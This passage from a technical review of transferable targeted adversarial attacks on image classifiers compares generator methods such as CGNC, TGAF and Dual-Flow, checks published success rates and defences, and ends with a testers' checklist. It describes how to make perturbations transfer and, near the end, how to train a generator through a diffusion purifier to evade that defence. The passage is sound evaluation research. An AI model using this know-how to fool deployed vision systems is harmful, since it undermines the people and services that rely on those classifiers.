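The concentrated perturbation now has a loss about 20 times as high, so training moves the generator towards the spread-out one.

The same holds for any number of patches. If patch $k$ adds $e_k$ to the lead, and the mask blanks each patch independently with probability $r$, the variance of the lead is

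$$r(1-r)\sum_k e_k^2.$$

The loss curve bends upwards, so a lead that varies more from step to step generally has a higher average loss. For a fixed total contribution, the sum of the patches' squared contributions is smallest when all patches contribute equally. Real networks don't simply add up patch contributions, but the mask should still push the generator towards spreading them evenly.

Spreading the pattern should help transfer because different networks rely on different parts of a photo. Planting many copies of the target in *Everywhere Attack* helps for the same reason.

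The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the mask works. Wang and colleagues show example images in which the perturbation looks denser after masked training, but neither they nor Fang and colleagues measure how concentrated the perturbations are. This would be easy to check by blanking one patch of a finished perturbation at a time and recording how far the target class's score falls.

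The mask could also help in other ways. It gives the surrogate more varied inputs, which Wang and colleagues mention as a benefit in itself. It also weakens the perturbation during training, so the generator has to reach the target with a perturbation below full strength. Multiplying the whole perturbation by 0.8 would weaken it about as much without favouring a spread-out pattern. If that worked as well as the mask, the concentration of the perturbation wouldn't be the main problem.

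### How much comes from the mask

In *Supplementary Material for "CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks"*, Fang, Kong and colleagues compare the shared generator with versions fine-tuned with and without the mask for each of the eight usual classes, to separate the effect of the mask from that of extra training. Success rates are averages over six victim models.

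| Target class | Shared, from ResNet-152 (%) | Plain fine-tuning (%) | Masked fine-tuning (%) | Shared, from Inception-v3 (%) | Plain fine-tuning (%) | Masked fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 72.1 | 73.6 | 78.4 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 81.6 |
| Barometer | 46.0 | 56.4 | 63.3 | 46.2 | 61.7 | 72.2 |
| Swing | 60.1 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 47.8 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| Pickelhaube | 51.0 | 45.8 | 56.5 | 38.8 | 48.3 | 52.4 |
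| Fig | 60.6 | 70.8 | 78.4 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 77.5 |
| Combination lock | 54.8 | 59.3 | 64.2 | 52.7 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Hand-held computer | 47.0 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| Rock python | 75.6 | 75.4 | 84.2 | 61.6 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| **Mean** | 58.4 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 70.0 |

The mask adds more than the fine-tuning does. With ResNet-152 as the source model, plain fine-tuning raises the mean by 4.0 points, and adding the mask raises it by another 6.5. With Inception-v3, the gains are 7.7 and 9.5 points.

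The mask is also far more reliable. It improves on plain fine-tuning in all 16 cases, by between 3.7 and 16.2 points. Plain fine-tuning changes the success rate by anywhere from −8.4 to +24.7 points, and lowers it in five of the 16 cases. If we treat the eight classes as a random sample, the standard error of plain fine-tuning's average gain is 2.2 points from ResNet-152 and 3.9 from Inception-v3. Both average gains are only about twice their standard errors, while the mask's average gains are more than six times theirs.

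Overfitting would explain why a class can get worse when the generator trains on nothing else. During shared training, the other seven classes limit how closely the weights can fit the surrogate's quirks for "rock python". Fine-tuning removes that limit. This fits Han and colleagues' conjecture that competition between targets leads to more general features. But a learning rate too high for fine-tuning could also explain the decline, and Fang and colleagues report no test with a lower one.

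Even with the mask, fine-tuning lowers the success rate for one class, "hand-held computer" (class 590), from 51.1% to 49.1% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. After fine-tuning, this class is the weakest of the eight with either surrogate, at just under 50%, so it may be a hard target. The gap between the best and worst classes also widens, from 25 to 33 points with Inception-v3 and from 30 to 35 with ResNet-152. A tester who fine-tunes should therefore compare the old and new generators for every class on a held-out network and keep whichever does better.

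### Against generators trained separately

Masked fine-tuning produces one generator per class, so single-target methods are the natural comparison. DGTA-PI, which guides its generator with a learned prototype of the target class, is the strongest of them in these experiments. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested it on the same eight classes in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*. The averages below cover six victim models.

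| Method | From Inception-v3 (%) | From ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 36.2 | 35.1 |
| CD-AP | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| TTP | 31.1 | 60.1 |
| DGTA-PI | 52.8 | 65.4 |
| CGNC, shared | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| CGNC, masked fine-tuning | 70.0 | 68.8 |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CGNC ties with DGTA-PI before fine-tuning and leads it by 17.2 points on average afterwards. (Fang and colleagues report a lead of 15.36 points, but their average includes the surrogate.) With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, fine-tuning takes CGNC from 7 points behind to 3.4 points ahead, although DGTA-PI still does slightly better on Inception-ResNet-v2 (47.6% to 45.7%) and VGG-16 (69.6% to 68.1%).

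Fine-tuning also helps against victim models trained to be more robust. On six of these, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it raises CGNC's average success rate from 51.1% to 58.3%, compared with 53.9% for DGTA-PI. CGNC also has the practical advantage of needing no photos of the target class. In an ablation by Feng and colleagues, DGTA-PI's success kept rising until the attacker had about 1,000 such photos.

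Some of the older figures are uncertain. Yang and colleagues measured 46.0% for TTP with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, while the table gives 31.1%. Both are well below 70.0%, but a gap this large between two runs of the same method is a reason not to rely on small differences.

The comparison also can't show whether starting from a shared generator helps, because CGNC also differs from DGTA-PI in its network, loss and use of a mask. The comparison lacks a control in which the same CGNC network is trained on one class from the start, with the mask. Training that network for 6.25 epochs would give it as many examples of its class as the fine-tuned generator gets, with 1.25 epochs matching the shared training and five matching the fine-tuning. If its success rate also reached about 70%, the shared stage would contribute nothing to that rate.

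The closest published experiment is TTAA, which trains each single-target generator with a mask from the start. In its ablation, the mask improved transfer for all three surrogate-victim pairs tested, so a mask can improve transfer without a shared generator. But TTAA uses a different network, different losses and only three target classes, so its success rates can't replace the control.

It is also unclear whether the generator has to specialise at all. Eight rounds of fine-tuning take 40 epochs. The attacker could instead use those 40 epochs to continue the shared training with the mask, which would give every class the same 6.25 epochs' worth of examples and leave only one network to store. Fang and colleagues don't report that experiment either, so part of the apparent benefit of specialising may just come from training longer.

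### What specialising costs

For $N$ target classes, CGNC needs ten epochs of shared training and five more for each class. Separate generators that train for $E$ epochs each need $N\times E$. Specialising therefore takes fewer epochs if

$$10+5N < NE.$$

With TTP's $E=20$, this is already true for one class, which takes 15 epochs rather than 20. For eight classes, the totals are 50 and 160, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' statement that their method saves over 100 epochs. As $N$ grows, the saving approaches a factor of four.

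But a CGNC epoch covers all 1.28 million photos in the ImageNet training set, while an epoch of Naseer and colleagues' TTP covers only 50,000, so one CGNC epoch is as long as about 26 TTP epochs.

| Target classes | Epochs, CGNC with fine-tuning | Epochs, separate TTP generators | Photos processed, CGNC (millions) | Photos processed, TTP (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
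| 8 | 50 | 160 | 64 | 8 |
| 50 | 260 | 1,000 | 333 | 50 |
| 200 | 1,010 | 4,000 | 1,293 | 200 |

For eight classes, CGNC with fine-tuning needs eight times as much training as TTP, measured in photos processed. Counting the altered copy of each photo that both methods also train on doesn't change the ratio. At 13 milliseconds per pass through the surrogate, as in the earlier estimates, fine-tuning CGNC to a single class takes about 46 hours, while training a TTP generator from scratch takes 7. The fine-tuning uses as many passes as about 43,000 Logit attacks.

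Fang and colleagues' claim may still be fair for the TTP generators in their own comparison. They write that the earlier generative methods, including TTP and DGTA-PI, use the whole ImageNet training set. Retraining TTP on that set for 20 epochs per class would take 160 full epochs for eight classes. However, Naseer and colleagues trained TTP differently, and the main DGTA-PI paper gives no number of epochs. The saving therefore depends on which version of the competing method a tester would run.

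Fine-tuning may also take fewer than five full epochs. A tester could save the generator after every 100,000 photos, measure each version on a held-out network and stop when the success rate levels off. The tester could also fine-tune only the classes that matter. If a shared generator covers 200 classes, specialising ten of them adds 50 epochs instead of 1,000.

### Dual-Flow gains much less

*Dual-Flow*, which edits photos with a diffusion model, applies the same idea to its shared generator. It trains the adapter a little longer with the target class fixed, blanking random squares of the change to the image at each step of the reverse flow. The next table compares the gains, again averaged over six victim models.

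| Generator and surrogate | Shared (%) | After masked fine-tuning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGNC, Inception-v3 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 |
| CGNC, ResNet-152 | 58.4 | 68.8 | 10.4 |
| Dual-Flow, Inception-v3 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 2.8 |
| Dual-Flow, ResNet-152 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 2.4 |

The *Dual-Flow* paper reports an average of 76.12% for the fine-tuned version with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. It describes the column as an average over black-box attacks only, but this figure includes the 93.65% on the surrogate itself. The six victim models alone average 73.20%. The shared version's average of 70.76% excludes the surrogate, so the real gain from fine-tuning is 2.4 points, not the 5.4-point difference between the printed averages.

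Masked fine-tuning gives a small improvement on all twelve pairs of surrogate and victim models. *Dual-Flow* does not include a fine-tuning run without the mask, so its results cannot show how much the mask contributes.

Dual-Flow may have little to gain from specialising because it loses little by sharing, but its fine-tuning was also very short. It ran for 10,000 steps with four photos each, or 40,000 photos per class, while CGNC's five epochs process 6.4 million. Dual-Flow's fine-tuning was also shorter relative to its shared training, which provides at most 50,000 photos per class. Fine-tuning adds 80% to that, while CGNC's adds 400% to its own shared training. *Dual-Flow* also lowers the learning rate for fine-tuning, from 0.000025 to 0.00001. A longer run might gain more, or it might start to overfit.

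The shared Dual-Flow generator already beats the eight fine-tuned CGNC generators, by 4.0 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and by 1.9 with ResNet-152. It leads on nine of the twelve model pairs. CGNC leads on VGG-16 with both surrogates and on DenseNet-121 with ResNet-152 (91.1% against 85.7%), and it runs much faster.

### Masking during shared training

If the mask accounts for most of the gain, it may be better to use it from the start of training. Liu and colleagues do this with TGAF, their shared generator conditioned on stored maps of the target classes. In each training step they divide the perturbation into a grid of $N$ by $N$ blocks of random sizes ($N$ is normally three) and blank two of them. They note that CGNC's mask, by contrast, uses blocks of fixed size and position.

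Their ablation compares TGAF's mask with CGNC's mask for one surrogate, and with no mask for the other.

| Surrogate | Mask | Six convolutional victims (%) | Three transformer-based victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | CGNC's | 59.7 | 34.6 |
| Inception-v3 | TGAF's | 68.9 | 46.3 |
| ResNet-152 | none | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| ResNet-152 | TGAF's | 64.3 | 48.6 |

With ResNet-152 as the source model, masking adds 4.3 points on convolutional victims and 9.1 on transformers. These gains are good for the effort, since masking requires no extra epochs and leaves the attacker with a single generator. The larger gain on transformers is consistent with the idea that a spread-out pattern depends less on which parts of the image a particular network uses.

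The result with Inception-v3 is harder to interpret. TGAF's mask beats CGNC's by 9.2 points on convolutional victims and 11.7 on transformers. However, no surrogate has results for all three options, so it's unknown whether CGNC's mask is better than none in shared training. It is also unclear how CGNC's mask was applied here, since CGNC uses it only during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues may have moved it into the shared training, in which case the gap comes from the shape and position of the blocks, or they may have kept CGNC's timing, in which case the shared generator had no mask.

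The choice of $N$ matters too. Two of the $N^2$ blocks cover $2/N^2$ of the image on average, so a coarser grid also removes more of the perturbation. The next table shows the results with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| Blocks per side | Share blanked on average (%) | Six convolutional victims (%) | Three transformer-based victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 63.5 | 46.0 |
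| 3 | 22.2 | 64.3 | 48.6 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 56.9 | 44.1 |

The best setting blanks about 22% of the perturbation, close to CGNC's mask ratio of 0.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a finely tuned setting. This is true for three and four blocks per side, but with two, TGAF falls 3 points below the version without a mask on convolutional victims. Blanking half the perturbation probably leaves the generator too little of the pattern to learn it well, but the blocks are also larger, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A tester who uses a mask should therefore start near 20% and vary the blanked share and the block size independently.

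With Inception-v3 as the source model, one TGAF generator using masking and stored maps comes within 1.1 points of eight fine-tuned CGNC generators. It trains for ten epochs instead of 50. With ResNet-152 as the source, it is 4.6 points behind, so fine-tuning may help more there. Liu and colleagues don't report fine-tuning TGAF to single classes. In CGNC's ablation, extra training without the mask added 4.0 to 7.7 points on average, but TGAF may gain less because its generator has already trained with a mask.

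## Checking reported success rates and testing defences

A difference of a few points between two generators' success rates means little if the rates come from different papers. The same attack's success rate can differ by almost 30 points between two victim models with the same name, as it does for C-GSP, the usual baseline for shared generators.

### One baseline with two sets of figures

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues report that their generator, C-GSP, succeeds on 66.9% of images against Inception-v4 and 66.6% against Inception-ResNet-v2. Fang and colleagues, comparing C-GSP with their own generator, CGNC, report that C-GSP succeeds on only 46.6% and 36.7% against the same two models. They also ran both generators on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

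| Victim | C-GSP, Yang and colleagues (%) | C-GSP, Fang and colleagues (%) | CGNC (%) | C-GSP, 50,000 images (%) | CGNC, 50,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 66.9 | 46.6 | 59.4 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6 | 36.7 | 48.1 | 36.0 | 46.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 42.5 | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| DenseNet | 46.4 | 46.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 65.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 40.0 | 40.0 | 51.3 | 41.9 | 53.4 |
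| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 56.3 |
| **Mean** | 51.1 | 42.7 | 52.8 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

CGNC's average lead over C-GSP is 1.7 points with the original C-GSP figures and 10.1 points with the C-GSP figures in the CGNC paper. In the larger test, where Fang and colleagues ran both generators themselves on all six victim models, the lead is 9.8 points.

The C-GSP generator in that test may be a poorly trained copy, because it reaches only 84.3% on its own surrogate, compared with 93.4% in the original paper. However, it seems to transfer just as well, averaging 42.4% on ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, compared with 42.2% for the original. The larger lead is therefore more credible than the smaller one.

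The two papers' results most likely conflict because they used different weights for Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the two papers' figures for C-GSP differ on these two victims and agree on the others. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, these two networks were also the easiest victims for CD-AP from Inception-v3, by more than 15 points. But in the 50,000-image test, Inception-ResNet-v2 is the hardest victim for C-GSP and the second hardest for CGNC. A different image size or pixel scaling could have the same effect.

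If the original weights were easier to attack, the 1.7-point lead was measured with C-GSP attacking easier networks than CGNC did. Readers could rule this out if papers named the source of every network. Byun (2023) does so in a supplement on clean feature mixup, which lists the TorchVision library as the source of Inception-v3 and the timm collection as the source of Inception-ResNet-v2.

Fang and colleagues also list C-GSP's 46.4% in the DenseNet row under DenseNet-121, but it is the result for DenseNet-201. The mistake is evident from their own defence tests, where C-GSP reaches 53.4% on DenseNet-121 after light JPEG compression, which would hardly raise the success rate by 7 points. Replacing 46.4% with the 57.3% from the larger test reduces CGNC's lead from 10.1 points to 8.3. A fair estimate of its advantage from Inception-v3 is therefore 8 to 10 points.

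The conflict also affects later papers. Liu et al. and *Dual-Flow* both reprint the original C-GSP figures beside new results for their own generators. On Inception-ResNet-v2, C-GSP therefore appears to beat TGAF by 66.6% to 63.2% and to equal Dual-Flow, although the victim models probably had different weights.

A similar problem affects the success rates reported on ViT-B. Fang and colleagues report 19.5% for CGNC when the attack transfers from ResNet-152, while Liu and colleagues report 34.8%. For C-GSP, they report 11.8% and 22.0% respectively. The two papers agree to within 0.1 points for both attacks on Visformer, another transformer-based network. They probably used different versions of ViT-B.

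When a known attack's success rate is far from the published one, a tester should find out why before testing a new attack. A quick way to start is to compare the discrepancy across several victim models. If it appears on only one or two of them, those models are the likely cause. If it appears on all of them, the likely cause is the generator or the surrogate model.

### Which victims to include

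The seven networks in the usual test are all convolutional and date from 2014 to 2017, so a high average over them is weak evidence of success against newer architectures. Naseer, Khan and colleagues note on the TTP code page that both per-image and generator-based targeted attacks transfer less well as the surrogate and the victim become less alike, for example in depth or skip connections.

Liu and colleagues tested four attacks on the same three transformer-based victims.

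| Attack | Inception-v3 to ViT-B (%) | to Visformer (%) | to Swin-T (%) | ResNet-152 to ViT-B (%) | to Visformer (%) | to Swin-T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, combined with CFM | 5.7 | 27.2 | 17.7 | 11.8 | 57.1 | 38.8 |
| C-GSP | 21.2 | 40.9 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 21.7 |
| CGNC | 24.8 | 52.4 | 28.2 | 34.8 | 58.7 | 40.8 |
| TGAF | 33.0 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 39.6 | 63.4 | 42.8 |

When its attacks are transferred from Inception-v3, TGAF has a success rate of 33.0% on ViT-B and 42.6% on Swin-T, compared with an average of 68.9% on convolutional victims. Its rate on Visformer, which combines convolutions with attention, is much closer to that average. A single success rate for "transformers" therefore depends heavily on which models are included.

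How the victim model was trained also affects the success rate. DeiT-B has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training recipe. In tests by Fang and colleagues, CGNC's success rate was 59.9% on DeiT-B and 19.5% on ViT-B, while C-GSP's was 35.6% and 11.8%. Attention layers alone evidently don't explain why ViT-B is hard to attack.

### Generators under one protocol

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues avoids many of these problems by running every attack on the same images and victims, with a budget of 16/255. Its three targeted generators are TTP, M3D and AIM. AIM takes its information about the target from an extra picture. The table compares these generators with two per-image attacks, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate for all five.

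| Attack | Three convolutional victims (%) | ViT (%) | Swin (%) | Four transformer-based victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 52.3 | 8.0 | 30.5 | 24.7 |
| AIM | 36.9 | 12.2 | 24.6 | 22.5 |
| M3D | 76.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 | 51.3 |
| Everywhere | 60.5 | 23.0 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| L2T | 82.8 | 41.5 | 84.3 | 73.7 |

M3D is clearly the best of the three generators, but L2T, a per-image attack, beats it by 22 points on transformers. Logit or SU alone is therefore a weak per-image baseline for a generator paper. The benchmark doesn't include C-GSP, CGNC or TGAF, so it can't show which shared generator is best.

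A common protocol also doesn't prevent mistakes in the tables. The benchmark lists a targeted success rate of 45.2% for OPS, another per-image attack, against an adversarially trained model on which no other targeted attack exceeds 0.3%. OPS's figures for the other defences are also far higher than other attacks' figures, except on one denoiser that most attacks get past. They look like untargeted rates, which could easily have been confused with targeted ones because the benchmark's printed formula for the success rate counts every wrong output as a success.

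### Budget and visibility

Fang and colleagues also tested smaller budgets, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| Attack and victim | 8/255 (%) | 12/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGNC on VGG-16 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 63.4 |
| C-GSP on VGG-16 | 15.5 | 32.1 | 45.9 |
| CGNC on Inception-v3 | 15.0 | 37.4 | 53.4 |
| C-GSP on Inception-v3 | 10.4 | 24.0 | 37.7 |
| CGNC on DenseNet-121 | 45.8 | 73.1 | 85.7 |

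Halving the perturbation budget cuts CGNC's success rate on VGG-16 by about two thirds. Its lead over C-GSP on that model shrinks from 17.5 percentage points to 6.0, although CGNC succeeds about 1.4 times as often as C-GSP at all three budgets. Leads in percentage points are therefore comparable only at the same budget.

The drop also depends on the victim model. At 8/255, CGNC keeps more than half of its 16/255 success rate on DenseNet-121 but less than a third on Inception-v3. A tester who cares about smaller perturbations has to measure success rates at those sizes, since a rate at 16/255 is a poor guide to them.

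Two attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible they are, because the budget limits only the largest change. Liu and colleagues compared the visibility of TGAF's and CGNC's perturbations. Both attacks produce images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 28 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of roughly 10 out of 255. TGAF does slightly worse on three other measures of image quality, including SSIM (0.801 against 0.814), which compares the structure of two images. These differences are small, so TGAF's higher success rate doesn't come from a much more visible perturbation.

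The tester should also attack with saved image files. During an experiment, a perturbed pixel can have a value such as 131.4, or 271 where the original was already white, and ordinary image files can't store either value. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG before testing them. Saving as PNG rounds each value and keeps it between 0 and 255. JPG also compresses the image, which is a mild defence.

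### Few classes and shared training data

With only eight target classes, CGNC's average success rate from ResNet-152 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Testing on 50,000 images instead of 1,000 barely reduces this error, because most of it comes from variation between classes.

When two generators aim at the same classes, the reliability of one's lead over the other depends on how much that lead varies from class to class. For plain fine-tuning of CGNC, the average gain over eight classes had a standard error of 2 to 4 points. If the lead varies by a similar amount, 1.7 points would be within the margin of error and 10 points would be well outside it. Training each generator twice from different random starting weights would show how much of the lead is due to chance in training.

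Nearly all these tests also use surrogates and victims trained on the same ImageNet photos. Yang and colleagues suggest that a generated pattern may work on several classifiers because training on the same data has taught them similar features for each class. An attacker without a surrogate trained on the victim's data could do much worse, which is the concern behind the leakage criticism.

*Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much harsher test. The victim models learned 100 classes in ten batches, and the attacker's training photos came from other classes. CGNC reached the target in 0.17% of attempts on CIFAR-100 and 0.06% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. MIM, an older per-image attack, averaged 21.6% and 20.8%, so the models were still vulnerable to targeted attacks. CGNC can therefore fail almost completely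 outside the usual test. But it wasn't designed for this setting, which changes the classes, the photos and the victim's weights all at once, so the results don't show which change is responsible.

### Robust victims that never saw an adversarial image

Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to attack by training it on perturbed images. In ensemble adversarial training, some of those perturbations come from attacks on other networks, so the classifier also learns to resist perturbations that transfer from one network to another.

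Fang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *Dual-Flow* all report averages over six "robust" victims, but only two of these, an Inception-v3 and an Inception-ResNet-v2, had adversarial training. The Inception-ResNet-v2 had the ensemble version. The other four are ResNet-50 networks trained on images altered in ordinary ways. The first was trained on stylised images, which keep an object's shape but change its texture. The second was trained on a mixture of stylised and normal images, and the third is the second after further training. The fourth was trained with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each image. The next table separates the two groups, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

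| Attack | Two adversarially trained victims (%) | Four ResNet-50s trained on altered images (%) | All six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, combined with CFM | 0.9 | 50.3 | 33.8 |
| C-GSP | 15.3 | 46.4 | 36.0 |
| CGNC | 24.5 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| TGAF | 30.2 | 69.9 | 56.7 |
| Dual-Flow | 49.3 | 75.8 | 66.9 |

The overall average obscures how poorly Everywhere performs against adversarial training. It also overstates the generators' strength, because some of the ResNet-50s are easy to fool. CGNC succeeds on 84.1% of images against the third ResNet-50, compared with 63.4% against an ordinary VGG-16. These networks are probably easier to attack because they share an architecture family with the surrogate.

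Dual-Flow's lead is largest on the two adversarially trained victim models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its average success rate on them is 55.1%, compared with 37.3% for TGAF and 23.5% for CGNC.

The C-GSP figures conflict here too. Against the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2, Yang and colleagues report 32.2% from Inception-v3 and Fang and colleagues report 18.0%. Different victim weights could again explain the gap, or the C-GSP generator that Fang and colleagues tested may have been trained without the method's blur, which matters a lot against hardened models.

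The adversarially trained model in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues is far harder to attack. TTP, M3D and AIM succeed on 0.1 to 0.2% of images against it, which is about the rate of random guessing. They succeed on only 0.2 to 0.4% against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. C-GSP, CGNC, TGAF and Dual-Flow have not been tested on a comparable model in published work, so their high success rates on the two Inception networks don't show that they beat adversarial training in general. A tester should add a network trained on strong, multi-step attacks.

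This protection seems to greatly reduce accuracy. In the benchmark's untargeted tests, the adversarially trained model misclassifies 39.7% of images under a simple per-image attack that transfers poorly to other models, and 38 to 46% under seven untargeted generators. The model probably gets many of these images wrong without any attack.

### JPEG compression, smoothing and coarser colours

Some defences alter the image before it reaches the classifier. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and smoothing replaces each pixel value with one based on its neighbours. Bit squeezing rounds colours to fewer levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale, which is about the size of the usual perturbation budget.

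Liu and colleagues tested all three with VGG-16 as the victim. For JPEG, a lower quality setting means stronger compression.

| Defence | CGNC from Inception-v3 (%) | TGAF from Inception-v3 (%) | CGNC from ResNet-152 (%) | TGAF from ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 | 65.2 |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 28.4 | 37.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
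| Gaussian smoothing | 34.1 | 36.6 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| 5-bit colours | 50.1 | 68.4 | 60.7 | 61.9 |
| 4-bit colours | 36.1 | 51.9 | 42.9 | 48.6 |

The surrogate makes a large difference to how well defences work. JPEG compression at quality 65 lowers TGAF's success rate by 33 points when the surrogate is Inception-v3, but by only 12 when it is ResNet-152. Perturbations from Inception-v3 apparently rely more on fine detail that compression and smoothing remove.

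A defence can also remove most of a gain. With Inception-v3 as the source model, TGAF leads CGNC by 18 points without a defence but by only 2.5 points under Gaussian smoothing. Most of TGAF's advantage on this victim evidently comes from fine detail that the smoothing removes.

The effect of a defence also depends on the victim model. At JPEG quality 75, CGNC from Inception-v3 loses about 19 points of success rate on VGG-16, but Fang and colleagues measured a loss of under 4 points on DenseNet-121. Testing on a single victim is therefore not enough to judge either the attack or the defence.

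The strength of the smoothing also affects comparisons. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, Dual-Flow reaches a 53.0% success rate under Gaussian smoothing. For CGNC, the *Dual-Flow* paper reports 28.3%, while Fang and colleagues report 43.0%. Dual-Flow leads by about 25 points or by 10, depending on which CGNC figure is used. A stronger blur in the newer experiment could explain why the two CGNC figures differ.

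HGD, a denoiser trained to restore the classifier's internal features, seems to barely help. Against it, TGAF reaches a success rate of 70.5% with Inception-v3 as the source model and 83.0% with ResNet-152, and M3D reaches 80.2% in the benchmark. However, HGD comes with its own classifier, so measuring the denoiser's effect would require running the same attacks on that classifier without it.

### Purification

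Purification tries to remove the perturbation. NRP uses a network trained to turn perturbed images back into clean ones. DiffPure adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NRP reduces TGAF's average success rate on the six convolutional victims from 68.9% to 7.2%. DiffPure reduces it to 0.5%, and under this defence neither TGAF nor CGNC reaches 1% on any victim. In the benchmark, the three generators succeed on 0.4 to 3.5% of images under NRP and 0.7 to 1.7% under DiffPure.

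The classifier can still be wrong when these rates are low. Liu and colleagues warn that purification also destroys some of the original picture, so the output may be neither the target nor the correct class. The benchmark's untargeted tests support this. Under DiffPure, generators built for untargeted attacks still cause error rates of 21 to 47%. A weak per-image attack causes only 8.7%, so most of the generators' errors come from their perturbations rather than from DiffPure.

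A tester should report how often the defended classifier outputs the target class, the correct class and any other class. Suppose a classifier defended by purification outputs the target class, "sea lion", for 0.5% of attacked panda photos, "panda" for 60% and something else for 39.5%. The targeted attack has failed, but the classifier is still unreliable because it mislabels 40% of the photos.

The attacks in these tests were also not designed for purification. An attacker who expects it can include the purifier $P$ in the training objective:

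$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\; c\sim\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(P(x+G_w(x,c))),\, c\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G_w(x,c)\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The second average runs over the purifier's random noise, so the generator must learn patterns that usually survive it. C-GSP uses its blur similarly. With DiffPure, the attacker would have to backpropagate through many denoising steps, which takes much more memory and time. To reduce both, the attacker could run the purifier normally but skip it when computing gradients, though this makes the updates less accurate.

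Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues test a generator trained this way. Their results show that DiffPure stops existing targeted generators, but an adapted one might do considerably better.

### A checklist for testers

1. Run a known attack first, with its official weights, and explain any large gap from its published rate.
2. Record the source and version of every network, along with the image size and pixel scaling.
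3. Include a strong per-image attack, such as L2T, as a baseline.
4. Test on several transformers, and on at least one victim trained on different data from the surrogate.
5. Save the perturbed images as PNG files, reload them and confirm that no pixel value has changed by more than the budget.
6. Report the rate for each victim and each target class, at 8/255 as well as 16/255.
7. Recompute published averages without the surrogate, because mistakes such as the one in *Dual-Flow*'s fine-tuning results are easy to miss.
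8. List adversarially trained victims separately from those trained on altered images.
9. For each defence, measure accuracy on clean images too, and train at least one attack with the defence in place.
10. State the computing time for both training and attacking, which Wang and colleagues also recommend.
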